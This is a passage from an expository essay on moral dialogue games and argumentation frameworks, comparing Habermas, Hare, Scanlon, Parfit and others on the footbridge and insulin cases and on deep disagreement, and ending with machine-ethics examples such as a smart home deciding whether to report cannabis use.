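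Acceptance here does not mean striking a bargain. The participants must accept the norm because the reasons for it convince them, and Habermas lists four conditions that make this possible:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is absent against their will.
- Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
- The participants mean what they say.
- No coercion affects their answers, so that only the better reasons do.

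The second condition is more familiar. *El desarrollo dialógico de la argumentación moral* (Romero 2020) compares it to the symmetry of Lorenzen's logical games, whose rules are the same whoever is playing. The third condition would rule out many of the earlier games, in which a player could speak for Kant without being a Kantian.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists rules that Habermas also borrowed from Alexy. They allow anyone able to speak and act to take part, introduce or question any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Habermas identifies such rules by asking whether denying one would contradict something that speaking presupposes, as saying "It is raining but I don't believe it" does.

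Critics have objected that these rules already contain a morality of equal respect, so any argument from them to morality is circular. Habermas replies that they govern only the discussion. Under these rules, a slaveholder could give slaves an equal say in a debate about slavery and still owe them nothing once it ended. But this reply makes it harder to see how the rules could support (U), which does constrain how people may treat one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics, and perhaps only one of his followers, thinks his derivation of (U) succeeds. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that the project needs openly moral premises about respect and reciprocity.

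Alexy (1988), in *Problems of Discourse Theory*, allows some of the rules to have moral content. He thinks this would be a fault only if practical rationality had to be free of moral content, if nobody could justify the rules, or if their content made them useless in practice. This seems to us the more candid position, though it means that someone who denies that everyone deserves equal consideration has lost before the discussion starts.

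Utilitarians and Kantians both accept equal consideration, so these rules favour neither side, but they don't produce agreement. Suppose the participants discuss one norm that requires pushing the man off the footbridge and another that forbids it. Since (U) takes people's values into account as well as their interests, a convinced Kantian can reject the first norm and a convinced utilitarian can reject the second. Neither norm is then valid unless somebody changes their mind.

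To consider whether more time would help, Alexy imagines an ideal discussion with unlimited time and participants, complete information, no prejudice, and a complete willingness to see things from other people's positions. He concludes that nobody can know whether it would end in agreement, because nobody can predict what real people would do under such unreal conditions. This is a problem for his definition of correctness, on which a norm is correct if it can result from the procedure. If the participants still disagreed, a norm and its opposite could both be correct. The footbridge case had the same structure in Dung's framework, where {U} and {K} were both preferred extensions.

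It is also unclear how much a real discussion adds to one person's reflection. Habermas insists on real participants, but a norm may affect people who are not yet born, so the participants must also speak for those who are absent. Critics reply that two people imagining everyone's point of view are hardly better placed than one. Alexy thinks that one person can approximate a discussion. That person can't be sure how others would come to see their own interests after hearing the arguments, but can make a reasonable guess, and Alexy doesn't think the uncertainty makes the test useless.

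### Taking the other person's place

Hare's test is for a person reflecting alone. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argues that people who make a moral judgement must be willing to apply it whichever position they occupy. For example, a creditor who thinks he ought to have his debtor imprisoned must ask whether his own creditor ought to do the same to him.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2006, expanded in 2008), model this kind of impartiality with Hal and Carla. They also follow Hare in holding that people form moral principles by thinking hard about particular cases. In their version of the story, Carla can replace the insulin before she needs it if either she or Hal can pay. If neither can, taking it will kill her.

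Each argument in the model concerns a particular person's life or freedom, where freedom means having money left. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that each person's life ranks above that person's freedom, and they consider five rankings that Hal might adopt.

| Hal's attitude | Ranking, from highest to lowest | Status of the acts it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | both lives equally, then both freedoms equally | obligatory |
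| Self-interested | his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | excusable |
| Noble | her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | praiseworthy |
| Sacrificial | her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | beyond what morality requires |
| Selfish | his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | prudent, but impermissible if no other ranking justifies them |

Prudence and morality therefore use the same facts and arguments, and differ only in the ranking. Prudence uses the selfish ranking, by which Hal should take the insulin and keep his money. Morality uses the impartial ranking, because people who consider the problem in the abstract don't know whether they will be Hal or Carla.

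Hal doesn't know whether Carla has money, so he needs a choice he can defend in either case. If he has money himself, he should take the insulin and pay for it. Payment is obligatory if Carla has no money and optional if she has some. Refusing to pay would risk her life for his freedom, which only the selfish ranking allows.

The case is harder when Hal has no money. Under the impartial ranking, he should take Carla's insulin if she can buy more and leave it if she can't. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking the insulin excusable, because if Hal leaves it, his death may only save Carla the price of some insulin.

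When neither Hal nor Carla has money, one of them will die whatever Hal does, so it is odd that an impartial ranking of their lives gives any verdict. It gives one because, in the model, the argument from Carla's life attacks the argument from Hal's life, but not the reverse, and an attack between equally ranked values succeeds. If the two arguments attacked each other, there would be two preferred extensions, and Hal could either take the insulin or leave it. Defending the one-way attack on the ground that taking someone's insulin is worse than letting oneself die would add a moral claim that the equal ranking doesn't include.

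The 2008 version reports two simulations by Alison Chorley and colleagues. In the first, when both Hal and Carla had money, neither acted until Carla's health became critical, because she was waiting for compensation and he wasn't willing to pay. She then bought the insulin herself, and Hal repaid her only if his ranking was noble or sacrificial.

The second simulation added a State that could supply insulin and fine Hal for failing to compensate Carla. If the State ranked its citizens' lives above its own resources, it always supplied the insulin. Carla then never bought any, and Hal compensated her only if he was noble or sacrificial, because her life was no longer in danger. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that even a selfish Hal would pay if he cared enough about the stigma of a fine.

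They conclude that a well-meaning State works against the development of a moral sense. But the simulated agents had fixed rankings, so their moral sense could neither develop nor decline. The results show what people with given priorities would do when the State removes a danger, which may be useful to a legislator, but they don't show which priorities are right.

A story about two people also can't show whether taking everyone's place means adding up their interests. Hare came to think it does. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that someone who fully imagined everyone's preferences would have to weigh them all as their own, and so would choose as a utilitarian does. On the footbridge, that person would imagine dying five times on the track and once in the fall. But in a value-based framework, the number of deaths would make no difference.

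### Comparing objections one by one

Scanlon also considers everyone's position, but he doesn't combine them. A person can reasonably reject a principle if their objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to the alternative. This avoids the problem (U) had on the footbridge, because a person can't veto a norm just by objecting to it.

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, turn this test into a procedure, using the rules and arguments of ASPIC+. They start from three conditions that Scanlon places on reasons for rejecting a principle:

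- **Personal.** The reason must concern the interests of someone the act affects. The value of a forest apart from anyone's interest in it does not count.
- **Individual.** The objection must be a particular person's own, so overall welfare does not count.
- **Generic.** The reason must be one that anyone in a similar position could give. Hal can object that he would die without insulin, but not that he is Hal.

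The procedure then has three steps. First, it records how strongly each person thinks each fact about the case bears on each of their values. Each person has a threshold for each value, and the procedure drops any reason that falls below it. Next, it puts the remaining reasons into a single framework, where they support arguments for or against the act. Each argument normally contains one moral reason from one person, along with undisputed facts that make the objection legitimate. Finally, it uses the weights of the moral reasons as priorities between the arguments, and the grounded extension gives the verdict, if there is one.

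Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use the example of a car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched to explain why they use a single framework. An earlier method built a separate framework for each person and accepted only the arguments that succeeded in all of them. There might then be no argument that succeeds in both the pedestrian's framework and the car owner's. In a single framework, the pedestrian's much stronger reason defeats the owner's.

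In the main example, a household assistant, such as a robot, knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. The assistant is talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, and has to decide whether to reveal the secret. The weights are as follows, and every threshold is 2.

| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The filter removes only the partner's privacy reason. Under one rule, a person has a privacy concern if the information is theirs and someone else would receive it. Under another, the assistant should not reveal the information if that person also finds it sensitive. Together, these rules give the smoker an argument for secrecy with a weight of 3. A further rule gives whoever would receive the information, in this case the partner, an argument for disclosure with a weight of 2, because knowing more helps people make their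 own choices. The smoker's autonomy reason also passed the filter, but it has no effect because the smoker isn't receiving the information.

The two arguments attack each other, but only the smoker's attack succeeds, because the smoker's reason weighs 3 and the partner's weighs 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, another rule would have undercut the argument for secrecy, and the assistant would have told the partner. If the partner's autonomy reason had also weighed 3, neither argument would be in the grounded extension and there would be no verdict.

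The number of reasons on each side makes no difference. If every member of the partner's family had an argument for disclosure with a weight of 2, the smoker's argument would still defeat each one. This goes further than Scanlon, who allows one person's burdens to be considered together. Suppose the smoker would lose both privacy and a job through disclosure, each with a weight of 3, and the partner's autonomy reason had a weight of 4. The partner would win, although the smoker might have more to lose overall. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues leave arguments with more than one moral reason to later work.

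The weights also fit poorly with the requirement that reasons be generic. Anyone can appeal to privacy, but the 3 represents how much this smoker cares about it. A more relaxed smoker in the same position, with a weight of 1, would have no argument. Scanlon's test instead depends on how much reason anyone in that position has to care. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could also exaggerate their weights to win.

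The filter can also let the weaker of two reasons win when people have different thresholds. Suppose a tolerant person with a threshold of 5 has a reason of weight 4, and a touchy person with a threshold of 2 has an opposing reason of weight 2. The procedure discards the tolerant person's reason before comparing the two, so the touchy person wins. One could reply that people may decide for themselves what to complain about, but it would be strange if someone lost protection against larger burdens by tolerating small ones.

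The framework currently shows which reason is strongest according to the weights it receives. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say they have not yet worked out how this corresponds to reasonable rejection. The framework also reaches its result in one step, without letting anyone reply or reconsider, so in this respect it is less like a dialogue than Bench-Capon's persuasion game.

### One person against many

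In the footbridge case, the framework lets each of the five people on the track argue that the man on the bridge should be pushed, since they will otherwise die. The man can argue against it, since he will die if pushed. If all six lives have the same weight, there is no verdict. If the man can add a weightier complaint about being used merely as a means, the verdict is not to push, however many people are on the track. No player can make the utilitarian's argument that five deaths are worse than one, because it isn't any one person's reason. The man can make the Kantian's argument as his own complaint, so the rules are not neutral between the two theories.

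Scanlon defends this restriction in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks that acting rightly means acting in ways we can justify to each person. No one person suffers the sum of many small losses, so nobody can raise that sum as their own objection. In his best-known example, equipment at a television station has crushed the hand of a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has another hour to run. Scanlon thinks that we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because each viewer's complaint is trivial compared with Jones's.

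Utilitarians can explain the verdict on Jones by the fact that a short interruption does very little harm, even to millions of people. But they must accept that some number of viewers would justify leaving him there. Rawls thought that balancing gains and losses this way ignores the separateness of persons. *Equality In Utilitarian Reasoning* (2006) quotes the utilitarian answer from Hare, that equality means "everyone counting for one, no one for more than one". The viewers are separate persons too, and a rule that ignores all but one of them doesn't seem to count each of them for one.

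This reply is more persuasive when the stakes are equal, as in the lifeboat case. Comparing the swimmers one by one produces a tie, but most people think the boat should go to the five rather than the one. Scanlon agrees, and argues that he can explain this without adding anything up. Suppose there is one swimmer on each side, so the rescuer may go either way. If a second swimmer joins one side and the rescuer may still go either way, that swimmer can complain that their life has made no difference. This is an individual's complaint, and Scanlon thinks meeting it requires letting the extra person break the tie.

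Michael Otsuka objected, in *Scanlon and the Claims of the Many versus the One* (2000), that this adds up claims after all. The second swimmer's claim only equals that of the single swimmer on the other side, so it breaks the tie only when combined with the first swimmer's claim. A contractualist can reply that the complaint is about being ignored, and that people can make it on their own behalf even if it involves someone else. We find Otsuka's objection hard to dismiss, because the complaint seems to assume that an additional person ought to change the result, which is the point in dispute.

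Another utilitarian reply, made by Alastair Norcross in *Comparing Harms* (1997), is that a lower speed limit would save lives, but we accept a higher one for many people's convenience. If that is permissible, small benefits to many people can apparently outweigh a few deaths. Some contractualists, including Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), answer that we should consider what each person could accept before anyone knows who will be harmed. Each driver saves time in exchange for a very small risk, and may find this worthwhile.

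This answer works for speed limits, but it may support the utilitarian's conclusion in other cases. If people are equally likely to be any of the six in the footbridge case, each is five times as likely to be on the track as on the bridge. Self-interest alone could then lead each of them to accept a norm that requires pushing. To avoid this, a contractualist can say that people are not permitted to consent in advance to a practice of using someone, or can judge the norm by the complaint of the person who actually dies. The second option brings back the problem about speed limits.

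As a compromise, Scanlon considers letting numbers count when the lesser harm is serious compared with the greater one, as blindness is compared with death. Saving many people from blindness could then take priority over saving one life, but sparing any number of people an interrupted football match could not. Utilitarians reply that if preventing many cases of blindness matters more than preventing one death, preventing far more cases of some slightly lesser harm matters more than that, and so on. After enough steps, sparing enough people fifteen minutes of missed football matters more than saving a life. To avoid this conclusion, the contractualist has to deny that these comparisons form a chain. This isn't absurd, since the comparisons in Kamm's café case didn't form a consistent ranking either, but it makes the theory harder to use when there are many options.

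The contractualist and the utilitarian therefore each have something to say at every stage. Their exchange is a good moral argument, and unfortunately a game with the ban in its rules excludes it. A designer could instead let the utilitarian offer the sum as a reason and let the contractualist attack the step from the sum to the verdict. ASPIC+ already allows this kind of attack, called undercutting.

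### Can the rules be neutral about equality?

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam, is meant to provide rules that favour no side. It describes an ideal discussion in which two parties identify their disagreement, agree on rules and starting points, exchange arguments, and decide who has made their case. Under its ten rules of conduct, for example, nobody may prevent the other party from stating or doubting a position, and a party whose defence fails must retract the position. Violations of the rules count as fallacies, but the parties themselves decide who is right.

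*Equality In Utilitarian Reasoning* tests this claim to neutrality with a case about hiring. A small firm hires a man over a slightly better-qualified woman because it fears the cost if she becomes pregnant. A utilitarian might defend the decision as a means to the greatest total happiness. Pragma-dialectics supplies five critical questions for arguments of this form, most of which resemble those of Atkinson and colleagues. The last is whether the end itself is acceptable.

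The paper compares these questions with four standard objections to utilitarianism. Three match the questions: nobody can measure happiness properly, happiness is not all that matters, and the greatest total may be unfairly distributed. The fourth is that utilitarianism has the wrong conception of equality, because it gives equal weight to everyone's preferences, including a preference that others suffer, and ignores special obligations to friends and family. According to the paper, none of the questions leads naturally to this objection.

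The last question seems to us to cover it. The utilitarian's end is a total in which every preference counts equally, and a critic can call that end unacceptable because it includes preferences that should not count. The paper suggests that utilitarians put their end beyond question by definition, and they may well do so, but the rules of the discussion do not entitle them to.

A deeper objection in the paper is that the rules forbid people to protect any position from criticism, yet protect that rule itself. This shows that the rules are not neutral towards someone whose deepest convictions are not open to discussion, but not that they favour the utilitarian over the Kantian, since both offer reasons for their views. The paper also argues that disputes about equality rest on axioms that no argument can settle. That may be true of some, but people can criticise an axiom by pointing out what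 follows from it, as Scanlon does with Jones and utilitarians do with the lifeboat.

Pragma-dialectics is fairer to the utilitarian than the contractualist framework is, but it offers less help in reaching a verdict because it has no standard for deciding when an attack on a moral position has succeeded. One of its rules does apply directly to the ban on adding up reasons. A party may not present a premise as an agreed starting point unless the other side has accepted it. A contractualist who wants to exclude the sum of five lives from a discussion with a utilitarian must therefore first argue for excluding it.

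## What follows when the parties still disagree at the end?

In a pragma-dialectical discussion, a party who fails to defend a position must retract it. But in the footbridge case, the utilitarian and the Kantian can both answer every question they face and still give opposite verdicts. Some dialogue games have rules that let players in this situation search for a shared goal or record that they have run out of arguments. Some philosophers think such a deadlock counts against the existence of moral facts, while Derek Parfit thought that the best versions of several rival theories don't conflict.

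### Four endings

A moral dialogue can end in agreement and still leave much of the original dispute open.

| Ending | Example | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| One party concedes | The utilitarian retracts "push" because the man is too light | Why pushing him would be wrong |
| Both accept an act for different reasons | Two colleagues choose the Italian restaurant, one for its price and one for its location | Which value matters more |
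| Both turn to a goal they share | Two directors divide a committee's work | Perhaps nothing |
| Both accept that they cannot agree | A driver and an insurer disagree about a car | The original claim |

Sutrop (2020), in *Deep Conceptual Moral Disagreements*, cites a distinction between consensus, which resolves a disagreement about what to believe, and compromise, which keeps the disagreement from causing practical harm. A compromise is enough for colleagues choosing a restaurant, but moral theorists usually want a consensus, which they are less likely to reach.

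### Agreeing to disagree

*A Dialogue Game to Offer an Agreement to Disagree*, by Lebbink, Witteman and Meyer, presents a game in which software agents can recognise that they cannot resolve a disagreement. In their example, a driver tells an insurer that his car is a Ferrari, and the insurer believes him. He then says the car is safe, but the insurer disagrees because it believes Ferraris are not safe. The driver rejects that rule. The insurer then proposes that they agree to disagree about the car's safety, and the driver accepts.

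A player may conclude that it is time to agree to disagree when four conditions hold:

- The player knows that the two of them disagree.
- The player knows that the other player knows this too.
- The player has already offered every belief that would have changed the other's mind.
- The player has already declined every belief that the other is known to hold and that would have changed the player's own mind.

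If the other player accepts the proposal, the disagreement becomes common knowledge between them. Lebbink and colleagues suggest that the players could then toss a coin or discuss the meaning of the disputed statement. In the footbridge case, neither side would let a coin toss decide whether to push the man, but discussing what counts as "using" someone might well help.

The result depends on the order the players speak in. Lebbink and colleagues generated 177 possible dialogues from the same starting beliefs, and these ended in three different states. Players accept any claim consistent with their current beliefs, reject any other, and never give up a belief. If the driver had mentioned safety first, the insurer would have believed him and then refused to believe the car was a Ferrari.

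These rules also make disagreements permanent. Suppose two players, each with consistent beliefs, contradict each other. Any argument that could change one player's mind would have to contradict something that player already believes, so the player will reject part of it. Ending this game in disagreement therefore shows little about whether the question has an answer. Lebbink and colleagues call the players in their example "rather stubborn" and plan to add a move for asking someone to forget a belief.

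The four conditions would be harder to meet in a game that allowed retraction, and meeting them would be more informative. Even then, an agreement to disagree about a moral question should probably be provisional, because the last condition covers only the beliefs that a player knows the other holds, and either side may later think of a new argument.

### Finding a goal that both parties share

The parties can reach a better ending when their conflicting demands are means to further goals. In 1994 the computer scientists Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni described a meeting in their department about who should sit on a new resources committee. The Director of Administration wanted only administrative officers, for efficiency. The Director of Research wanted elected members as well, for democracy. It became clear that the Director of Administration expected the committee only to administer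 resources, while the Director of Research expected it to make policy. The solution was to have a resources committee of administrators administer resources and to leave policy to the head-of-sections committee, which represented the whole department.

This solution was not one of the original options, so ranking efficiency and democracy would not have produced it. *Formal Reconciliatory Dialogue Based on Shift from Forward to Backward Deliberation* (Kido and Cerutti, 2016) therefore lets players reason both forward, from a goal to a means, and backward, from a goal to something further that it would achieve.

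| Direction | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Forward from democracy | The committee should be democratic, and elections would make it so | Hold elections |
| Forward from efficiency | The committee should be efficient, and elections would make it inefficient | Do not hold elections |
| Backward from democracy | The committee should be democratic, it makes policy, and a democratic committee would make fair policy | Policy should be fair |
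| Forward from fairness | Policy should be fair, and it will be if the head-of-sections committee, which represents many interests, makes it | Let the head-of-sections committee make policy |
| Forward from efficiency | The committee should be efficient, and a committee of administrators would be | Appoint only administrators |

The players may ask "why?" about each claim and premise. The two conclusions about elections attack each other, so neither is in the grounded extension, just as with U and K. The last two conclusions are in the grounded extension because the players can answer every question about them. Neither player could have reached the policy solution alone, because in Kido and Cerutti's version one knows that the head-of-sections committee represents many interests, and the other knows that this would make its policy fair.

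Backward reasoning is risky, because people do not want everything that follows from what they want. Kido and Cerutti assume that a democratic committee would make less effective policy, so the same reasoning could lead from wanting a democratic committee to the conclusion that ineffective policy is desirable. Another player can block this by arguing that an efficient committee would make policy effective, and that effective policy is therefore desirable. The method relies on somebody raising this objection. Players also cannot challenge a statement put forward as a fact, a weakness Kido and Cerutti acknowledge.

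The solution satisfies the Director of Research only if the point of elections was fair policy. Someone who thought department members had a right to elect the people who control the department's resources would still want elections. A Kantian is in a similar position, since respect for persons isn't a means to anything else.

Utilitarians and Kantians share the more general aim of treating people as equals, but they disagree about what it requires, so reasoning from it leads back to the same conflict. The directors also had two jobs that they could give to separate committees, whereas the decision on the bridge can't be divided.

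### When argument runs out

Perhaps no set of rules could help, because argument needs some agreement to start from. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 1985) gives the example of two people planning their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue about this because they both know the local roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream. People who argue productively also share ways of settling disputes, as baseball fans do when they consult a record book.

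In what Fogelin calls a deep disagreement, the parties' underlying principles clash. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and careful, and may agree on all the facts. One of his examples is affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas benefit some individuals who were not disadvantaged by prejudice and burden others who gained nothing from it. Supporters reply that the white majority discriminated against black people as a group, so the group has a claim to redress. The opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while the supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin sees no way to decide between these assumptions. He thinks argument in such cases is impossible, not just inconclusive, because the parties lack the shared background it requires.

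The parties could state their underlying principles and argue about them directly. Fogelin doubts that this would help, because behind a principle such as "the fetus is a person" there is usually a system of beliefs and ways of living that support one another. Sutrop recommends it anyway, since people who can't resolve a disagreement can still learn why they have it. On Sutrop's account, some moral disagreements are conceptual, and resolving them would require people to adopt perspectives that are unavailable to them. Sutrop suggests four sources of such disagreements: fundamental values that cannot be compared, different ideas of a good life, different motivating reasons, and different concepts of morality itself.

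The dispute between utilitarians and Kantians only partly fits these descriptions. Their principles clash, and they have no shared source that would settle which is right. But they accept the same logic and many of the same verdicts, and each side tries to show that the other's principle has unacceptable implications. That looks like argument, even if it is inconclusive. Each perspective also seems available to the other side, since a utilitarian can learn to speak well for Kant in a dialogue game.

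Other philosophers have questioned how much follows from Fogelin's examples. Dale Turner and Larry Wright distinguish the claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from the more radical claim that no rational means can. For instance, someone might change their mind for good reason after living among the people a policy affects, without hearing a new argument. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects Fogelin's thesis and counts a dispute as rationally resolved if both parties suspend judgement. Suspending judgement may be the right response in a seminar, but for someone on the bridge it has the same result as deciding not to act.

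### Does persistent disagreement count against moral facts?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The argument from disagreement begins with the observation that informed, rational people still disagree about moral questions. If there were moral facts, one might expect such people to converge on them, so their continued disagreement may be because there are no moral facts to discover.

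In *Moral Disagreement*, Tersman (2021) cites an ancient argument from Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because some people think a thing is good while others think it is bad. Modern opponents of realism draw different conclusions. J. L. Mackie held that moral claims are meant to describe objective values and are all false, because there are no such values. Expressivists think moral claims mainly express attitudes, and relativists think they are true only relative to a society or a standard.

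Sutrop lists four replies that realists have made:

- **People have no access to the truth.** Pushing the man could be wrong even if nobody can find out that it is. This is consistent, but it makes moral facts useless for deciding what to do.
- **The disagreement is only apparent or verbal.** Klenk, in *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, explores the idea that many apparent moral disagreements are really about how to use language. But a dispute about whether to push someone remains after the parties have agreed on their words.
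- **Some values have no common measure.** Seethaler, in *Faultless Persistent and Deep Moral Disagreement*, argues that a realist who accepts several basic principles, with no general ranking among them, can easily explain why neither party is at fault.
- **Some disagreements have no resolution, but this does not affect ethics as a whole.** There may be no answer about the footbridge even if it is a fact that torture is wrong.

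The last two replies may be the most promising, but a realist who uses them for the footbridge case may have to give up the idea that either the utilitarian or the Kantian has the complete truth about morality.

Realists can also object that the argument proves too much. Philosophers disagree just as persistently about whether there are moral facts, so if persistent disagreement showed that a question had no answer, that question would have no answer either. An opponent of realism can make the weaker claim that disagreement is only some evidence against moral facts. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the disagreement would survive better information and more careful reasoning. The record of a dialogue game can show that two players have corrected their factual mistakes and answered each other's questions. It can't show what they would think after every possible argument, which,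 as Alexy said of his ideal discussion, nobody can predict.

### One aim, different calculations

Disagreement can also have a more ordinary cause. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue that people with the same moral aim may reach different verdicts because they use their limited capacity for reasoning differently. Breadth, *b*, is the number of individuals or groups that a person considers separately plus the number of interactions between them. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead the person looks. In their simplified model, the cost of reasoning must stay within a budget *B*:

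α*b* + β*bH*^*p* ≤ *B*,

where α and β are positive and *p* is at least 1. Considering more people therefore means looking less far ahead. If *p* is 1, doubling the breadth cuts the affordable depth by at least half.

Their example is a small online network with two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who links the two pairs. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. The table gives the value of each policy. Values closer to zero are better because they mean less polarisation and less disagreement between neighbours.

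| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Sanctioning the connector stops polarisation from spreading at first, but the connector's resentment later affects the whole network. So two moderators who want the same thing will disagree if one looks two steps ahead and the other looks ten. Too little breadth can also lead a moderator to sanction the connector, because someone who treats the extremists and the connector as a single group cannot choose to sanction only the extremists.

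Kanwal and colleagues extend this idea to moral theories, using what they call caricatures. The utilitarian considers many people and adds up their welfare. The contractualist considers a few people in depth and protects whoever fares worst. The deontologist saves effort by excluding some acts from consideration, and the virtuous person acts from trained habits without looking ahead. Each could be a sensible strategy in some circumstances.

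This is a useful account of disagreements over complicated policies, and players in a dialogue could test it by asking how far ahead each of them has looked. But the model measures every strategy against one fixed objective, total welfare over time, which a person with unlimited capacity would maximise. Contractualists and Kantians do not regard their theories as shortcuts to that objective. The footbridge case also requires little calculation, since there are six people and everyone knows what will happen to them. One could say that the Kantian is following a rule that works well in harder cases, but then the two sides will disagree about whether to follow it in this easy one.

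### Parfit's argument for convergence

Parfit took the possibility of permanent disagreement seriously because he was a realist. In *On What Matters*, he argued that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists had been "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

He began with a revised version of Kant's universal law test, according to which everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. The argument then runs as follows:

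1. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
2. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose those principles.
3. Nobody's other reasons, including self-interest, decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
4. So everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best.
5. There are no significantly worse principles that everyone could rationally choose.
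6. So the Kantian test selects the principles that would make things go best, which are also those of rule consequentialism.

Parfit then connected this result to contractualism by arguing that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, because someone would have a stronger objection to any alternative. This step requires Scanlon to give up his restriction to individual objections.

The third step is demanding because it must hold even for people who would lose out. Suppose the best principles required pushing the man off the bridge. Parfit would say the man could rationally choose them, because his reasons to save himself and his reasons to save several strangers are only roughly comparable, so he could rationally act on either. Anyone who thinks the man has decisive reason to protect his own life will reject the argument at this step.

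Kantians object instead to Parfit's rule that people may not reject a principle on the grounds that the acts it permits are wrong. The rule avoids circularity, since the test is supposed to explain which acts are wrong, but it also prevents Kantians from objecting that a principle permits wrongfully using someone. The contractualist framework put utilitarians at a similar disadvantage by excluding sums of different people's benefits and burdens.

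Some of Parfit's commentators doubted that his starting point was Kantian at all. Barbara Herman argued that his method, which relies on the value of outcomes, does not fit Kant's theory. Susan Wolf thought that the traditions express distinct values, and that it would be no tragedy if morality had no single set of underlying principles.

Even if the argument succeeds, the parties may still disagree about their reasons. Parfit considered whether a principle permitting people to kill one person to save others would cause widespread anxiety and mistrust. If so, the best principles might forbid pushing, and the rule consequentialist would agree with the Kantian's verdict. But the rule consequentialist would object to pushing because permitting it would make other people anxious and mistrustful, which is not why the Kantian thinks it is wrong to use a man to stop the trolley.

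### Is moral reasoning a dialogue by nature?

How much a deadlock matters also depends on whether dialogue is part of what morality is, or just a good way to study it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) notes Habermas's view that treating moral reasoning as solitary seriously distorts it. The blogger thiagovscoelho defends a related view about what moral words mean. On this view, people use them mainly when someone has to defend their conduct against a challenge, and an act is obligatory if a person who failed to do it would have no acceptable defence.

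This explains why people naturally respond to moral claims by asking "why?". It also explains how a vague rule such as "love your neighbour as yourself" can guide behaviour. The rule rarely picks out a single act, but it limits how people can defend what they did.

The opposing argument is that moral reasoning usually starts with a person asking what they themselves ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it this way, though it allows that the reasoner may be a group. It also says there is serious reason to doubt that anyone can properly hand over their moral judgement to a group, even if they may take other people's opinions into account. Someone on the footbridge has to decide alone, with no time for discussion.

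Defenders of the dialogical view can reply that a solitary person imagines challenges and answers them, so that conscience acts as the other speaker. But chess players also imagine their opponents' replies, and the quality of a move still doesn't depend on a conversation. A person's defence of an act presumably succeeds because the reasons in it are good, and those reasons could be good even if nobody asked for them. It therefore seems more plausible that dialogue is a model of moral reasoning than its essence.

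According to thiagovscoelho, an argument has no determinate winner if competent judges who follow its rules reach different verdicts. If the rightness of an act consists in the success of its defence, permanent disagreement among competent judges about the footbridge case would mean there is no answer about whether to push. If dialogue is only a model, there may still be an answer, and the judges may disagree because nobody has found the argument that would settle it.

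## How could a machine use such a dialogue to decide what to do?

A machine that has to act within seconds can't wait for people to settle a moral disagreement, so its designers need a rule for what it does when the arguments conflict. Some researchers let the machine run the argument itself, using norms that people wrote beforehand. Others train it on the results of many such arguments, or have it check whether it could defend each act after every possible outcome. These methods make the machine's reasons easier to inspect, but someone still has to write the norms and decide which take priority.

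### A smart home detects cannabis

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagine a house that monitors its own air and detects cannabis smoke in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. To decide, it consults a "moral council", which the paper compares to the cricket who advises Pinocchio. The council has a software avatar for each stakeholder, or party with an interest in how the machine behaves. Here the stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the law. Each avatar supplies norms or claims, and the software combines these with the sensor readings to build five arguments.

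| | Argument | Source | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Don't call the police, because it is for the parents to deal with a child's bad behaviour | parents | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Call the police, because a minor who smokes cannabis is breaking the law | law | health, legality |
| C | Don't call the police, because a company should do good to its customers and protect their privacy | manufacturer | good to customers, privacy |
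| D | If the smoking is for a medical purpose, one can't infer that it is illegal | child | none |
| E | The smoking is recreational | observation | none |

B conflicts with both A and C. D undercuts B, but E defeats D. This leaves two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}, so the arguments don't settle whether to call the police. If the smoking were medical, they would settle it, because D would defeat B and leave A and C accepted.

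Liao and colleagues break the tie by ranking the values, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, and health. Under what they call the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second set, the first contains one that ranks at least as high. {B, E} wins because its values include legality, so the house calls the police. With a complete ranking, the principle only compares the highest value on each side, so the five values behind A and C cannot outweigh legality. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would not call the police.

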